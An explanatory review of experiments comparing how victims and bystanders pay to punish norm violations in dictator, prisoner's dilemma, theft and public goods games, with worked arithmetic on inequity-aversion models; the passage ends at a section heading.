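# Victims' and bystanders' punishment of the same norm violation

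## What are second-party and third-party punishment, and why compare them?

*Social norms and human cooperation* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) defines a social norm as a standard of behaviour that rests on widely shared beliefs about how members of a group ought to act in a given situation. When someone breaks a norm, the victim may punish the offender, and so may a bystander who saw the act but lost nothing by it. Economists and psychologists call the first second-party punishment and the other third-party punishment, because they count the offender as the first party, the victim as the second and the bystander as the third.

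Suppose a driver dents a parked car while reversing and leaves without a note. The car's owner and a passer-by both see it happen. Either of them can give up an afternoon to make a statement to the police, and the driver will then have to pay a fine. The owner's insurer covers the repair either way, so a statement would achieve nothing beyond the fine. The driver is the offender, the owner is the victim and the passer-by is the bystander. Making the statement is costly punishment, meaning that the punisher gives up something of their own to make another person worse off and gets no material return.

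Biologists often use the word "punishment" more narrowly. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) starts from the classic definition, in which the punisher takes a temporary loss and later recovers it because the target behaves better towards them. Most experiments that compare victims with bystanders are designed to prevent this later gain.

In the laboratory, players gain and lose points, which the experimenter converts into money at the end. In *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher gave one player 100 points and let that player pass up to 50 of them to a second player who had none. A bystander with 50 points could then spend some to reduce the first player's earnings, and each point spent took away three. If the first player passes nothing and the bystander spends 10 points, the first player drops from 100 to 70, the bystander drops from 50 to 40, and the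 second player stays at zero. The punishment earns nobody any points, so a bystander who cared only about money would have kept all 50.

### Four games and where the punishment comes in

The game just described is a dictator game with a punishment stage added. In the plain version, one player, the dictator, divides a sum, and the recipient must accept the division. The players are anonymous and get their roles at random, so Fehr and Fischbacher saw no good reason for the dictator to end up richer and took an equal split to be the norm. Passing 40 is a small violation of that norm, and passing nothing is the largest.

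Recipients need points before they can punish as well, so Fehr and Fischbacher gave them 50 after the transfer, and gave dictators another 50 to keep the difference between the two the same. In one condition recipients could punish their own dictator, and in the other they could punish only a different group's dictator, as bystanders. Punishers in both conditions therefore had experience of depending on a dictator, and the conditions differed in whether the dictator they could punish was the one who had decided their payoff. The groups formed a chain, so that no two punishers could trade favours by punishing each other's dictators.

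In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to keep their points (defect) or pass them to each other (cooperate). In Fehr and Fischbacher's version, each player has 10 points, and the experimenter triples whatever a player passes on. If both pass, each ends with 30, and if both keep, each ends with 10. If only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other with 40. A player earns more by keeping whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both passed. Fehr and Fischbacher read the norm as conditional cooperation, which excuses defection when the other player also defects, so the clear violation is defecting on a cooperator. After both players have chosen, victims and bystanders get new points to spend on punishment. A victim can punish their partner, and a bystander can punish a member of another pair.

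In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends 10 and the second keeps all 30, the first player is the victim of a breach of trust. The experimenter can then let either the first player or someone who watched the exchange punish the second player.

The ultimatum game needs no extra stage for punishment. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *Severity over source* (Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler, 2026) cites the rejection of an unequal offer as an example of second-party punishment. It fits the definition, because a responder who turns down 20 points out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 from the proposer. But a bystander has no offer to turn down, so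 rejection has no exact third-party equivalent. An experimenter could let a bystander veto the deal, but the veto would cost the bystander nothing unless the experimenter added a charge, and it would wipe out the victim's 20 points along with the proposer's 80. Rejections and a bystander's deductions in some other game therefore differ in much more than who is punishing.

A comparison of the two roles should also keep the violation the same. Twardawski and colleagues used a game in which one participant could steal points from another, and varied only whether the victim or an uninvolved observer could punish the theft. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put AI language models in both roles, but with a different offence in each. In the victim's game, the model has given its partner 50 points, which the experiment doubles, and the partner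 has given nothing back. The model is left with 50 points and the partner with 200. In the bystander's game, one player takes points from another, which leaves the taker with 130, the player who was robbed with 50 and the model with its original 100. The victim is therefore 150 points behind a partner who withheld help, while the bystander is 30 points behind a thief. A difference in punishment between these games could come from the role, the kind of offence or the gap in points.

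### Fee and fine

The fee is what punishment costs the punisher, and the fine is what it takes from the offender. Fehr and Fischbacher set the ratio of fee to fine at 1:3. Li and Shirado set it at 1:5, so removing 30 points costs 6. In the ultimatum game the ratio depends on the offer. Rejecting 20 out of 100 gives 1:4 and rejecting 40 gives 1:1.5, so a low offer is cheaper to punish than a higher one. Some experimenters set the fine as a percentage of the offender's earnings, so the same fee takes more from a rich offender than from a poor one. Others vary the fee. *Outraged AI* (2025), which put people and language models in the bystander's position, drew it at random between 0 and 9 points over 60 rounds.

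The fee-to-fine ratio also affects the possible motives for punishing. At 1:3, each point a punisher spends brings them two points closer to the offender's earnings, while at 1:1 the gap doesn't change. Raihani and Bshary point out that when the fine is larger than the fee, punishers could always have a competitive motive, because punishing improves their standing relative to the target whether or not the target did anything wrong.

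### One-shot games and the strategy method

Most experiments that compare victims with bystanders are one-shot and anonymous, meaning that the players meet once, usually through computers, and never learn who the others were. If they were going to meet again, a victim might punish to get better treatment next time, and a bystander might punish to gain a reputation that discourages others from mistreating them. A single anonymous round removes both motives. Fehr and Fischbacher also avoided words such as "punish" and "sanction" in their instructions and used "deduction points" instead, so that the wording would not suggest what a decent person ought to do.

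Raihani and Bshary criticize the design on two grounds. They suggest that people's psychology may have been shaped by encounters that were rarely one-off or unobserved, so players may instinctively protect their reputation even when it is not at stake. They also note that players in these games can often do little except punish or refrain, whereas people outside the laboratory can withdraw their help or avoid the offender.

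Many of the experiments use the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do after each possible act. A bystander in the dictator game chooses a deduction for each possible transfer (0, 10, and so on up to 50), and the computer applies the one that matches the dictator's actual transfer. Asking an ultimatum responder for the smallest offer they would accept is a shorter version of this method. The alternative is the direct-response method, in which players learn what happened and then react.

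The strategy method yields more data than direct response. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give the example of a game with 66 pairs in which only five first movers made the choice that gave the second mover a decision. Direct response would have produced five observations, and the strategy method produced 66. But people may respond less emotionally to a hypothetical offence than to a real one. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods and found no difference in sixteen, a clear difference in four and mixed results in nine. Punishment did seem to be substantially lower under the strategy method. However, they found no difference between experimental conditions that appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response, which gives some reassurance that a difference between victims and bystanders found this way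 is real. The size of that difference is less certain. If actually being wronged provokes stronger emotion than watching does, deciding in advance could lower victims' punishment more than bystanders' and make the difference look too small.

### Measuring the victim-bystander gap

The victim-bystander gap is punishment by victims minus punishment by bystanders for the same violation. Researchers measure it by frequency (the share of people in each role who punish at all) and by amount (the average spent per person, including those who spend nothing).

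The frequency and amount of punishment can give opposite results. Suppose that five of ten victims of an offence punish, spending 12 points each, and eight of ten bystanders punish, spending 3 points each. Then 50% of victims punish against 80% of bystanders, a gap of minus 30 percentage points, but victims spend 6 points on average against bystanders' 2.4, a gap of plus 3.6 points. Someone who looked only at frequency would report that bystanders punish more, even though victims spend more on average.

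The gap is missing when victims and bystanders punish equally, and reversed when bystanders punish more. Either result can hold on one measure and fail on the other, so a report of either means little unless the reader knows which measure it refers to. Some designs allow only one measure. Li and Shirado let participants either remove 30 points or do nothing, so every punisher spent the same 6 points, and victims and bystanders could differ only in the share who punished.

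### Why the comparison matters

People who are hurt tend to retaliate, and Fehr and Fischbacher argued that this makes a victim's punishment hard to interpret. The impulse to retaliate may have nothing to do with any standard of behaviour. A victim who pays to punish a selfish dictator may believe that dictators should share, or may just resent getting nothing. Rewards are similarly hard to interpret, because someone who benefits from another's good conduct may repay it out of gratitude without caring about the norm.

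Unlike a victim, a bystander has lost nothing to the offence and so has nothing to retaliate for. Punishing also costs the bystander money, which can't be recovered in a one-shot anonymous game. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that if bystanders still pay to punish, and pay more the further the act falls short of the standard, a norm must be motivating them. On this argument, bystanders' punishment shows more clearly than victims' what people think is right, and researchers came to use it to find out which norms a group has and how strong they are.

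Studying bystanders instead of victims rules out revenge as a motive for punishment, but it leaves envy unless the experimenter also evens out what the bystander and the offender earn. In the dictator game, a dictator who passes nothing holds 100 points while the bystander holds 50. If the bystander spends 10 points to remove 30 from the dictator, the gap between them shrinks from 50 to 30. Someone who simply disliked being poorer than the dictator would do the same, with no thought for the recipient. Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2012), in *An exploration of third and second party punishment in ten simple games*, concluded that many bystanders do not punish impartially or in line with a norm, even though the violation does not affect them. Norms can also be studied without punishment. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured what dictators,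 recipients and disinterested third parties each thought the norm for giving was, which separates people's views of the norm from what they will pay to uphold it.

Bystanders can also enforce norms against the many violations that hurt no particular person very much. Fehr and Fischbacher's examples are not voting and shirking in a large work team. If only victims punished, norms against such conduct would have few enforcers. Goeschl and Jarke (2014) observe in *Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring* that in many settings, only one kind of punisher is available. Many legal systems forbid victims to take their own revenge and hand the decision to outsiders, and some environmental damage has no directly affected party. A society that moves punishment from victims to outsiders needs to know whether outsiders will punish as much. In laboratory games with people, they usually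 punish less.

Two explanations for why bystanders punish less than victims have received the most attention. According to the self-interest account, victims punish more because the offence has made them poorer and left them further behind the offender. According to the anger account, being wronged makes people angrier than watching someone else be wronged, and people pay to punish in proportion to their anger.

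## How much less do bystanders punish?

Fehr and Fischbacher knew of no earlier study that had measured how strongly bystanders punish compared with victims. They made the comparison in a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, with students from two universities in Zurich. Bystanders punished in both games, but less severely than victims did.

### The dictator game

Ninety-two people took part, half as dictators and half as recipients. Each recipient could punish their own dictator in the victim condition and another group's dictator in the bystander condition. No two recipients could punish each other's dictators.

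The conditions also differed in what recipients knew. Bystanders learned how much their own dictator had given them before they decided on punishment, while victims chose a deduction for each possible transfer without knowing which one their dictator had made. Fehr and Fischbacher told bystanders the amount because they would otherwise have guessed it, and only a known transfer could be included in the statistical analysis. The amount bystanders received had no significant effect on how much they punished the other dictator.

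Victims assigned 0.454 deduction points for each point that a dictator withheld below an equal split, and bystanders assigned 0.207. On these estimates, victims assign about 23 more deduction points to a dictator who passes nothing than to one who shares equally, and bystanders assign about 10 more. Dictators in this version could also pass more than half. When they passed half or more, victims and bystanders both deducted very little, and about the same amount. So victims reacted more strongly to the violation itself, and were not simply readier to take points from people. Also, 26% of victims never punished at any transfer, compared with 39% of bystanders.

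Fehr and Fischbacher estimated the two slopes from only half of the data, the condition each recipient played first. Every recipient played both conditions, some starting as victims and others as bystanders, and nobody knew during the first that a second would follow. Fehr and Fischbacher left out the second condition because they found that the first affected it. Bystanders spent 3.5 points less if they had already played as victims. The slopes therefore compare different people rather than the same people in both roles.

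Leaving out the second conditions made a gap harder to find, because the bystanders who punished most stayed in the analysis. It also left a small sample of 24 victims and 22 bystanders, judging by the number of observations. The difference between the slopes is 0.247 and statistically significant, but based on the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.46. The experiment is therefore good evidence that victims punish more than bystanders, though the evidence that they punish twice as much is weak.

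A separate dictator game by Fehr and Fischbacher, in which the bystanders had never been recipients, gives another reason for caution about the size of the difference. Its 22 bystanders spent 0.28 points for each point withheld, and about 60% of them punished at every transfer below 50. The victims' 0.454 points is 1.6 times that amount, instead of 2.2 times. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and different stakes (a point was worth 0.30 Swiss francs in one and 0.13 in the other).

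### The prisoner's dilemma

Ninety-four people played the prisoner's dilemma, and each then received 20 more points to use for punishing. Condition order had strong effects here too, so Fehr and Fischbacher used only each person's first condition, which left 48 victims and 46 bystanders. Bystanders chose separate deductions for a defector whose partner had cooperated and for a defector whose partner had also defected.

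| Who could punish the defector | Average spent | Share who punished | Average among those who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 8.40 | 66.7% | 12.6 |
| Bystander, when the defector's partner cooperated | 3.09 | 58.7% | 5.3 |
| Bystander, when the defector's partner also defected | 1.43 | 32.6% | 4.4 |

When the defector had exploited a cooperator, bystanders punished almost as often as victims. The difference was eight percentage points, or about four people in a group of this size, and could easily be due to chance. The gap in spending is much larger and comes mostly from how severely people punished. Bystanders who punished spent 5.3 points on average, compared with 12.6 for victims who punished. A game in which every punisher had to spend the same fixed sum would have shown hardly any gap.

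The victims' row includes some players who had defected themselves, so it is cleaner to compare only the punishers who had cooperated. These players spent an average of 9.21 points on a defector as victims and 3.65 as bystanders, a significant difference. Nearly the same share punished in each role (69% of victims and 68% of bystanders), so the gap among cooperators was in how severely they punished. A cooperator whose partner defected had lost all 10 of the original points and held only the 20 new ones, so victims spent nearly half of what they had. A cooperating bystander also held 20 points if their own partner had defected, but 50 if their partner had cooperated.

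Defectors hardly showed the gap. They spent 2.67 points punishing another defector as victims and 1.93 as bystanders, and the difference was not significant. But only six of the 48 players in the victim condition had defected, and three of those six punished, so the test could have missed even a large gap. These six were also victims in a weaker sense, since a defector whose partner also defects has little to complain about if the norm is conditional cooperation.

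More players cooperated in the victim condition (42 of 48) than in the bystander condition (31 of 46), perhaps because they expected a betrayed partner to punish harder than a stranger. Some of the cooperating victims may therefore have been people who would have defected under a weaker threat. Defectors generally punished less, so including these people would have lowered the victims' average. Among willing cooperators, the gap between victims and bystanders could be somewhat larger than the observed one (9.21 against 3.65).

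### Does the violation still pay?

Each deduction point takes one point from the punisher and three from the dictator. For each extra point a dictator keeps, the victim assigns 0.454 deduction points, which take away 1.36 points and leave the dictator 0.36 worse off. A bystander assigns 0.207, which take away 0.62 and leave the dictator 0.38 better off. Two bystanders who each punished as much as one does alone would take away 1.24, leaving the dictator 0.24 worse off.

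This fits fairly well with the average punishment that dictators actually faced. They did best by splitting equally when victims could punish, and by passing 10 when only bystanders could. The most common transfer was 50 in the victim condition and zero in the bystander condition, although the average transfer did not differ.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 10 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. A victim's 8.40 punishment points took 25.2 points from the defector, far more than the gain. A bystander's 3.09 took 9.27, slightly less than the gain. Bystanders also punished cooperators a little (0.59 points on average, which took 1.77 from them), so a player who exploited a cooperator still finished 2.5 points ahead of one who cooperated. Two such bystanders would have put the defector 5 points behind. When the defector's partner had also defected, bystanders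 punished so lightly that it would have taken five of them to put the defector behind.

Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing the norm in their experiment would take more than one bystander, and that outside the laboratory there is often more than one. The arithmetic depends on the 1:3 ratio and on a bystander punishing just as hard when somebody else might do it instead, neither of which they tested. At a 1:2 ratio, even a victim's punishment in the dictator game would cost the dictator only 0.91 points per point withheld, so withholding would be profitable. The dictator-game estimates are also imprecise enough that the true slope for victims could be 0.3, in which case a single victim would not make withholding unprofitable either.

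### Punishment between groups

A decade later, Goeschl and Jarke knew of only two other studies that had compared the roles directly. One was Leibbrandt and López-Pérez's study of ten games. The other was Carpenter and Matthews's *Norm Enforcement* (2012), which used a public goods game with 200 participants at an American college. Each member of a group of four had 25 units of money and could put any number of them into a common pot. Every unit in the pot paid half a unit to each of the four members, so contributing benefited the group but lost the contributor money. A member who contributed nothing therefore harmed the other three. Two groups played side by side, and the members of the other group were the bystanders. Players saw what everybody had contributed before they punished, and each unit they spent on punishment took two from the person punished.

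In one version of the game, only one of the two groups could punish outsiders. A third of the participants punished somebody in their own group, while two of the 20 people who could punish an outsider (10%) did so. Average spending on punishment was 1.40 units for a player's own group and 0.20 for the other group. This seven-to-one ratio is the widest gap in any of the comparisons, but also the least certain because so few people could punish outsiders.

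The gap nearly closed when both groups could punish each other's members. When they did so at the same time, 30% of participants punished inside their group and 30% outside it, and average spending was 0.78 and 0.65. When one group went second, after seeing how much the first had spent on punishing outsiders, the shares were 43% and 38% and the average amounts 1.23 and 1.18. Carpenter and Matthews explain the rise in bystanders' punishment by reciprocity between groups. In their account, people punish the other group's free riders because that group has punished theirs, or because they expect it to. Fehr and Fischbacher's design prevented this kind of exchange. Near-equal punishment in these versions therefore doesn't mean that people minded a stranger's loss as much as their own. The gap also narrowed partly because spending within groups was lower in both versions than in the one-way version.

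Carpenter and Matthews also found that people punished members of their own group less often when outsiders could punish too. Bystanders, like these victims, may hold back when somebody else can punish, so two bystanders may remove less than twice as much as one would alone.

Bystanders in Carpenter and Matthews's experiment punished far less often than those in Fehr and Fischbacher's separate dictator game, about 60% of whom punished. Carpenter and Matthews suspected that earlier experiments had encouraged punishment by giving bystanders nothing else to do. Their own participants had first decided what to contribute, and could also punish inside their group. If they are right, the usual design makes bystanders look more willing to punish than they are. It would not necessarily distort the gap between victims and bystanders as much, because in Fehr and Fischbacher's matched comparison both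 had first made or received a transfer, and both could punish exactly one person.

Some of the victims' spending in the public goods game also punished people who had broken no norm. When only group members could punish each other, about 13% of what they spent went to punishing players who had contributed 20 or more of their 25 units. Bystanders punished players who had contributed less than their group's average. Comparing total spending therefore overstates how much less bystanders punished the violation itself. This was less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where victims spent only 0.67 points on punishing a cooperator and bystanders spent 0.59 or 0.69.

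The closest to a direct replication is one condition of Goeschl and Jarke's experiment. They rebuilt the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and the same 1:3 ratio, but gave players 40 points for the second stage instead of 20. In two further conditions, players had to pay to treat a defector differently from a cooperator, which is equivalent to paying to find out what the other player did. Goeschl and Jarke concluded that punishment by victims and bystanders is more similar than different, but that conclusion is mainly about how people respond to the price of information. Both victims and bystanders distinguished less between defectors and cooperators when information cost something, and bystanders were no more careful than victims about whom they punished. Victims and bystanders could respond to the price in the same way and still spend different amounts on punishment, so the finding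 does not contradict a gap in severity.

### Theft in the Justice Game

Two later studies used theft instead of a failure to share. Stallen, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Responding to Injustice*, designed the Justice Game for use in a brain scanner. Two players start with 200 chips each, and one of them, the taker, may take up to 100 from the other. The participant is either the player who may lose chips or an observer who also has 200 chips. In either role, the participant can spend up to 100 chips on punishment, and each chip spent removes three from the taker. The experimenters programmed the takers' choices but told participants that real people had made them. They also told participants that only one player's decision would determine the punishment, so an observer had no reason to leave punishment to the victim.

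The 54 participants, all young men, spent an average of 38.07 chips on punishment as victims and 23.52 as bystanders. Victims spent 1.6 times as much even though the theft had left them with fewer chips. Half of the men had inhaled the hormone oxytocin, which did not affect average spending. Even a single bystander made stealing unprofitable in this game, because takers who stole took 62.5 chips on average and lost about 71 when a bystander spent 23.52 on punishing them. The number of bystanders needed to enforce a norm therefore depends on the offence as well as on how much less bystanders punish than victims. Stallen and colleagues chose theft because earlier work suggested that people see it as a worse violation than an unfair share.

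Stallen and colleagues separated the decision to punish from the decision how much by fitting a model with two numbers for each person in each role. The first is the weight a person gives to punishing compared with keeping chips. It averaged 0.65 for victims and 0.64 for bystanders, which was not a significant difference. The second is the number of chips a person is prepared to spend for each chip stolen, and it was significantly higher for victims, at 0.75 against 0.60. This looks like the result from the prisoner's dilemma, where victims and bystanders were about equally likely to punish but victims punished harder. However, participants chose only a number of chips in each round, so the division into two decisions comes from the model, not from direct observation. The model also predicted the chosen amount less than half of the time.

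Civai, Huijsmans and Sanfey (2019), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations*, observed the two decisions separately. In their version of the Justice Game, participants first chose whether to act, and those who did then set an amount. The 38 participants punished more as victims than as bystanders, with effect sizes of 0.47 for frequency and 0.44 for amount. (An effect size is an average difference measured in units of how much people vary, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The comparison of amounts included people who never punished, so much of the gap in amount may have come from the gap in frequency. The pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap was almost entirely in severity, is therefore not a general rule.

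Each participant in both studies played both victim and bystander. This may raise the same problem that led Fehr and Fischbacher to discard half of their data, since playing the victim could make a stranger's loss look minor by contrast. Civai and colleagues had half of their participants start in each role and found no effect of order. Stallen and colleagues mixed the roles from round to round, so they can't rule out such a contrast. But contrast can't explain the whole gap, because Fehr and Fischbacher found it between people who had so far played only one role.

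### The size of the gap

The largest study, also one of the newest, is by Twardawski and colleagues, who compared 245 people. Out of a maximum of seven points, victims spent 2.40 on punishing a thief and bystanders spent 2.05. The difference is highly significant but small (an effect size of 0.31), with victims spending 17% more. The thefts were real decisions by other participants, 194 of whom stole, taking an average of 11.3 out of a possible 15 points. Victims' punishment also followed the amount stolen a little more closely than bystanders' did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.37). This resembles the dictator game result, where victims' deductions rose faster as the transfer shrank.

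Smaller studies have produced larger effects. Stallen and colleagues' figures for 54 participants give an effect size of about 0.8. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014), which kept the number of players the same for both roles, gives 0.81 for the frequency of punishment and 0.65 for the amount. Small samples give more variable estimates, and researchers are more likely to publish large ones, so some of these figures are probably too high. The experiments also differ in the offence, the money at stake and the range of punishments, any of which could change the size of the gap. Twardawski and colleagues' result deserves the most weight as a measure of the gap in a game like theirs, but it doesn't show that the much larger gap Fehr and Fischbacher found in the prisoner's dilemma was due to chance.

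A meta-analysis could help to separate these possibilities, but there does not seem to be one for the amounts that people spend. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Social Punishment* (2020) combined brain-imaging studies of both kinds of punishment. It found shared activity in regions including the anterior insula, and some differences between the roles, but brain activity does not show how many points people would pay. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (2024) reproduces the results of both Fehr and Fischbacher and Stallen and colleagues in simulations. These show that a particular model of people's motives can generate the gap, but they are not a replication because they add no new participants.

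These experiments clearly show that bystanders spend less on punishment than victims do in the situation they share, where an anonymous stranger wrongs someone once and bystanders have nothing to gain by punishing. This held whether the offence was keeping money, betraying a cooperator or stealing, and whether people committed themselves in advance or reacted to what had happened. Many participants were students or other young adults in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States, so the finding is less certain for other populations. Bystanders spent 37% of what victims spent in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, 62% in Stallen and colleagues' Justice Game and 85% in Twardawski and colleagues' theft game. These figures exclude the public goods game, because one version rests on two punishers and the others let groups trade punishment. The gap in how many people punish is less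 consistent, and it was close to zero among the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

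## Does the gap follow from the punisher's own payoff?

If victims punish more because the offence leaves them further behind the offender in payoff, the victim-bystander gap has little to do with norms. This part of the self-interest account is easy to test because an economic model predicts how large the gap should be.

### What inequity aversion predicts

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the model in 1999. It assumes that people care about their own payoff but also dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. If a person has x points and someone else has y, the person's utility (a measure of how much they like the outcome) is

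U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the person's own payoff. The second applies only when they are behind, and α is how much each point of the shortfall bothers them. The third applies only when they are ahead, and β is how much each point of the lead bothers them. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α. For a selfish person, α and β are both zero.

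With more than two people, the model averages the comparisons with all the others. The algebra is simpler if punishers compare themselves only with the dictator they can punish. Fehr and Fischbacher used a dictator game to compare the roles. In it, a dictator who passes t of the 100 points and then receives another 50 has 150 − t. The victim has 50 + t, and a bystander has 50 + s, where s is what the bystander's own dictator passed.

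When the punisher has less than the dictator, each point spent on punishment narrows the gap by two points. This adds 2α to the punisher's utility and subtracts 1, so punishing raises utility if α is above one half. Such a punisher spends until the two payoffs are equal, because spending more would cost money and put them ahead. Someone with α below one half spends nothing.

If the dictator passes t points and the bystander has received s points from another dictator, the victim starts 100 − 2t points behind the dictator and can equalise by spending 50 − t. The bystander starts 100 − t − s points behind and can equalise by spending (100 − t − s)/2. For example, if t is 20 and s is 30, the dictator has 130 points, the victim 70 and the bystander 80. The victim would spend 30, which leaves the victim and the dictator with 40 each. The bystander would spend 25, which leaves the bystander and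 the dictator with 55 each.

For every point the dictator withholds, the victim spends one more point and the bystander half a point more, because withholding makes the dictator richer and the victim poorer but leaves the bystander's points unchanged. If the same share of people in each role has α above one half, bystanders' deductions should therefore rise half as fast as victims'. Fehr and Fischbacher's estimates were 0.207 for bystanders and 0.454 for victims, a ratio of 0.46. The model would produce these averages if 41% of bystanders and 45% of victims equalised and everyone else did nothing.

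The prediction is also fairly accurate in the prisoner's dilemma. After everyone receives 20 extra points, a defector who exploited a cooperator has 60. The betrayed cooperator has 20 and would have to spend all of them to match the defector, leaving both at zero. A cooperating bystander has 50 or 20, depending on whether their own partner cooperated, and would spend 5 or 20. About two-thirds of the players in the bystander condition cooperated, so these bystanders would spend about 10 on average, again half of what victims would spend. Cooperating bystanders actually spent 40% as much as victims did.

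In Stallen and colleagues' Justice Game, a thief who takes 60 chips ends up 120 ahead of the victim and 60 ahead of the observer, so the model again predicts a ratio of one half. The observed ratio was 0.62. Goeschl and Jarke found an even higher ratio when they repeated the prisoner's dilemma with 22 people. Victims spent 7.6 points punishing a defector, and bystanders spent 6.0 if the defector had exploited a cooperator. The difference was not significant in such a small group.

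These matches are weaker evidence than they may seem. Given Fehr and Fischbacher's standard errors, the true ratio in the dictator game could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8, so predictions of one third or two thirds would have fitted as well. They also point out that the anger account predicts a gap in the same direction, because a low transfer hurts the person who receives it more than it hurts an onlooker.

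### Bystanders' own payoffs made little difference

The model also predicts that bystanders will punish less if their own dictator was generous, because they are then less far behind the dictator they can punish. In the formula (100 − t − s)/2, one more point for the bystander reduces punishment by as much as one more point for the other dictator's recipient. Bystanders' deductions fell by 0.207 points for each extra point that the recipient got, so they should also have fallen by about 0.207 for each extra point that the bystander got.

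Fehr and Fischbacher estimated that bystanders spent 0.106 points more, not less, for each point they had received, with a standard error of 0.085. The increase could be due to chance, but the estimate is about three standard errors from the predicted decrease, even allowing for uncertainty in both numbers. The model also implies that a bystander who received nothing would spend 25 points punishing a dictator who split equally, since that dictator has 100 points and the bystander only 50. If 41% of bystanders did this, average spending would be about 10 points, but the regression estimate is about 2.

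A richer bystander can also afford to punish more, which could hide some of the effect of being less far behind. The same complication affects a more direct test. *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand, 2015) varied how much money bystanders started with. Bystanders with less money reported more envy, but they did not punish significantly more or less. Punishment was related to anger but not to envy. Two experiments have therefore failed to find that bystanders punish more when they are further behind. Envy could still be an important motive in both, but only if the effect of having more to spend cancelled it out each time.

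Some bystanders also punish offenders who are poorer than they are. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, Fehr and Fischbacher used as bystanders 24 people who had not played the game themselves. When one player exploited the other, the defector had 55 points and the bystander 40. Eleven bystanders punished, spending 7.3 points on average, almost exactly the 7.5 that would have equalised their payoff with the defector's. When both players defected, each had 25 points and the bystander 40, yet five of the 24 bystanders still spent points to punish. The average for all 24 was only 0.58 points per defector, but inequity aversion predicts no spending at all, because each point spent increased the bystander's lead.

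### Other models of social preferences

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared their results with several other economic models of why people give up money to affect what others get. Matthew Rabin's model, and a later one by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, assume that people reciprocate kind and unkind treatment. A selfish dictator has been unkind to the victim but has done nothing to the bystander, so these models predict that victims punish and bystanders never do. The gap would then equal the full amount that victims spend on punishment.

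Most bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's three-player dictator game punished, which contradicts Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's proposal that people want a fair share of the total payoff. The bystander has 50 of the 150 points, exactly a third, whatever the dictator passes, and so has no reason to punish under this proposal. The prediction would be the same if bystanders started with less. A bystander with 30 of 130 points has 23.1% of the total. Spending one point on punishment removes four points from the total and leaves the bystander with 29 of 126, or 23.0%, which is further from a fair share.

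David Levine's model assumes that people will pay to hurt those who have shown they are selfish or spiteful. A dictator who passes nothing looks equally selfish to the victim and to a bystander, so the model predicts that both punish equally. It also predicts that the amount a bystander received makes no difference, since it carries no information about somebody else's dictator. Only the second prediction is right, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's model correctly predicts the gap but wrongly predicts that the amount the bystander received matters.

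In another model, by Armin Falk and Fischbacher, people see inequality as unfair and punish in response, but don't aim to equalize payoffs. It predicts the gap for the same reason as Fehr and Schmidt's model, and is wrong in the same way about what bystanders have received. None of these models accounts for all the results. One way to do so would be to combine Levine's motive, which both roles share, with a second motive that only the victim has. The size of the gap would then depend on the second motive, which could be about payoffs or about having been wronged.

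### Punishing people for being richer

The strongest support for the payoff account comes from Leibbrandt and López-Pérez's ten simple games. In each game, one player chose how to distribute money, and participants could then punish, once as the affected party and once as a bystander. Two decision rules were enough to account for everyone's choices: some participants were selfish and the rest were inequity averse. *The Envious Punisher* (Leibbrandt and López-Pérez, 2008), an earlier version of the study, described the second group as envious. Participants in both roles punished people who were richer than they were, including people who had made no choice and so could not have violated a norm.

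Goeschl and Jarke also report that bystanders in this study punished dictators who had become the richest player, even if the dictator had shared equally with the recipient, and that bystanders punished as intensely as victims did. The equal intensity fits the idea that both roles respond to how far ahead the other person is. It doesn't prove that idea, because Levine's model also predicts equal punishment, although that model can't explain why people would punish someone who made no choice.

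Goeschl and Jarke doubt that the result applies to other kinds of game. They suggest that people focus on the distribution when they make a series of decisions about distributing money, whereas a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game may bring out other motives. The behavior of the bystanders who punished two poorer defectors supports this view.

*Different Carrots and Different Sticks* (Leibbrandt and López-Pérez, 2014) later separated payoff comparisons from harm, though only for people affected by the other player's choice. The first player chose between two distributions of points, and the second player could then pay 5 points to add or remove up to 100 of the first player's points. In one game, the first player could take 200 points and leave the second player 150, or take 250 and leave 100. A first player who took 200 had been as kind as the game allowed but was still richer, so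 inequity aversion predicts punishment and reciprocity predicts a reward. In another game, the first player got 100 points either way and could give the second player 200 or 300. Giving 200 was needlessly harmful but still left the first player with less than the second, so reciprocity predicts punishment and inequity aversion predicts a reward.

Across four such games, monetary punishment depended most on whether the first player ended up richer, and to some extent on whether the punisher had been harmed. A second group of participants could pay the same 5 points to send a message of approval or disapproval that affected nobody's earnings. They disapproved of choices that harmed them or departed from an equal split, and comparisons with the other player's payoff mattered less. People who pay to reduce someone's earnings are therefore not necessarily expressing disapproval of what that person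 did. If envy increases victims' monetary punishment, victims could spend more than bystanders even when both disapprove of the offence equally.

### Theft that leaves the thief behind

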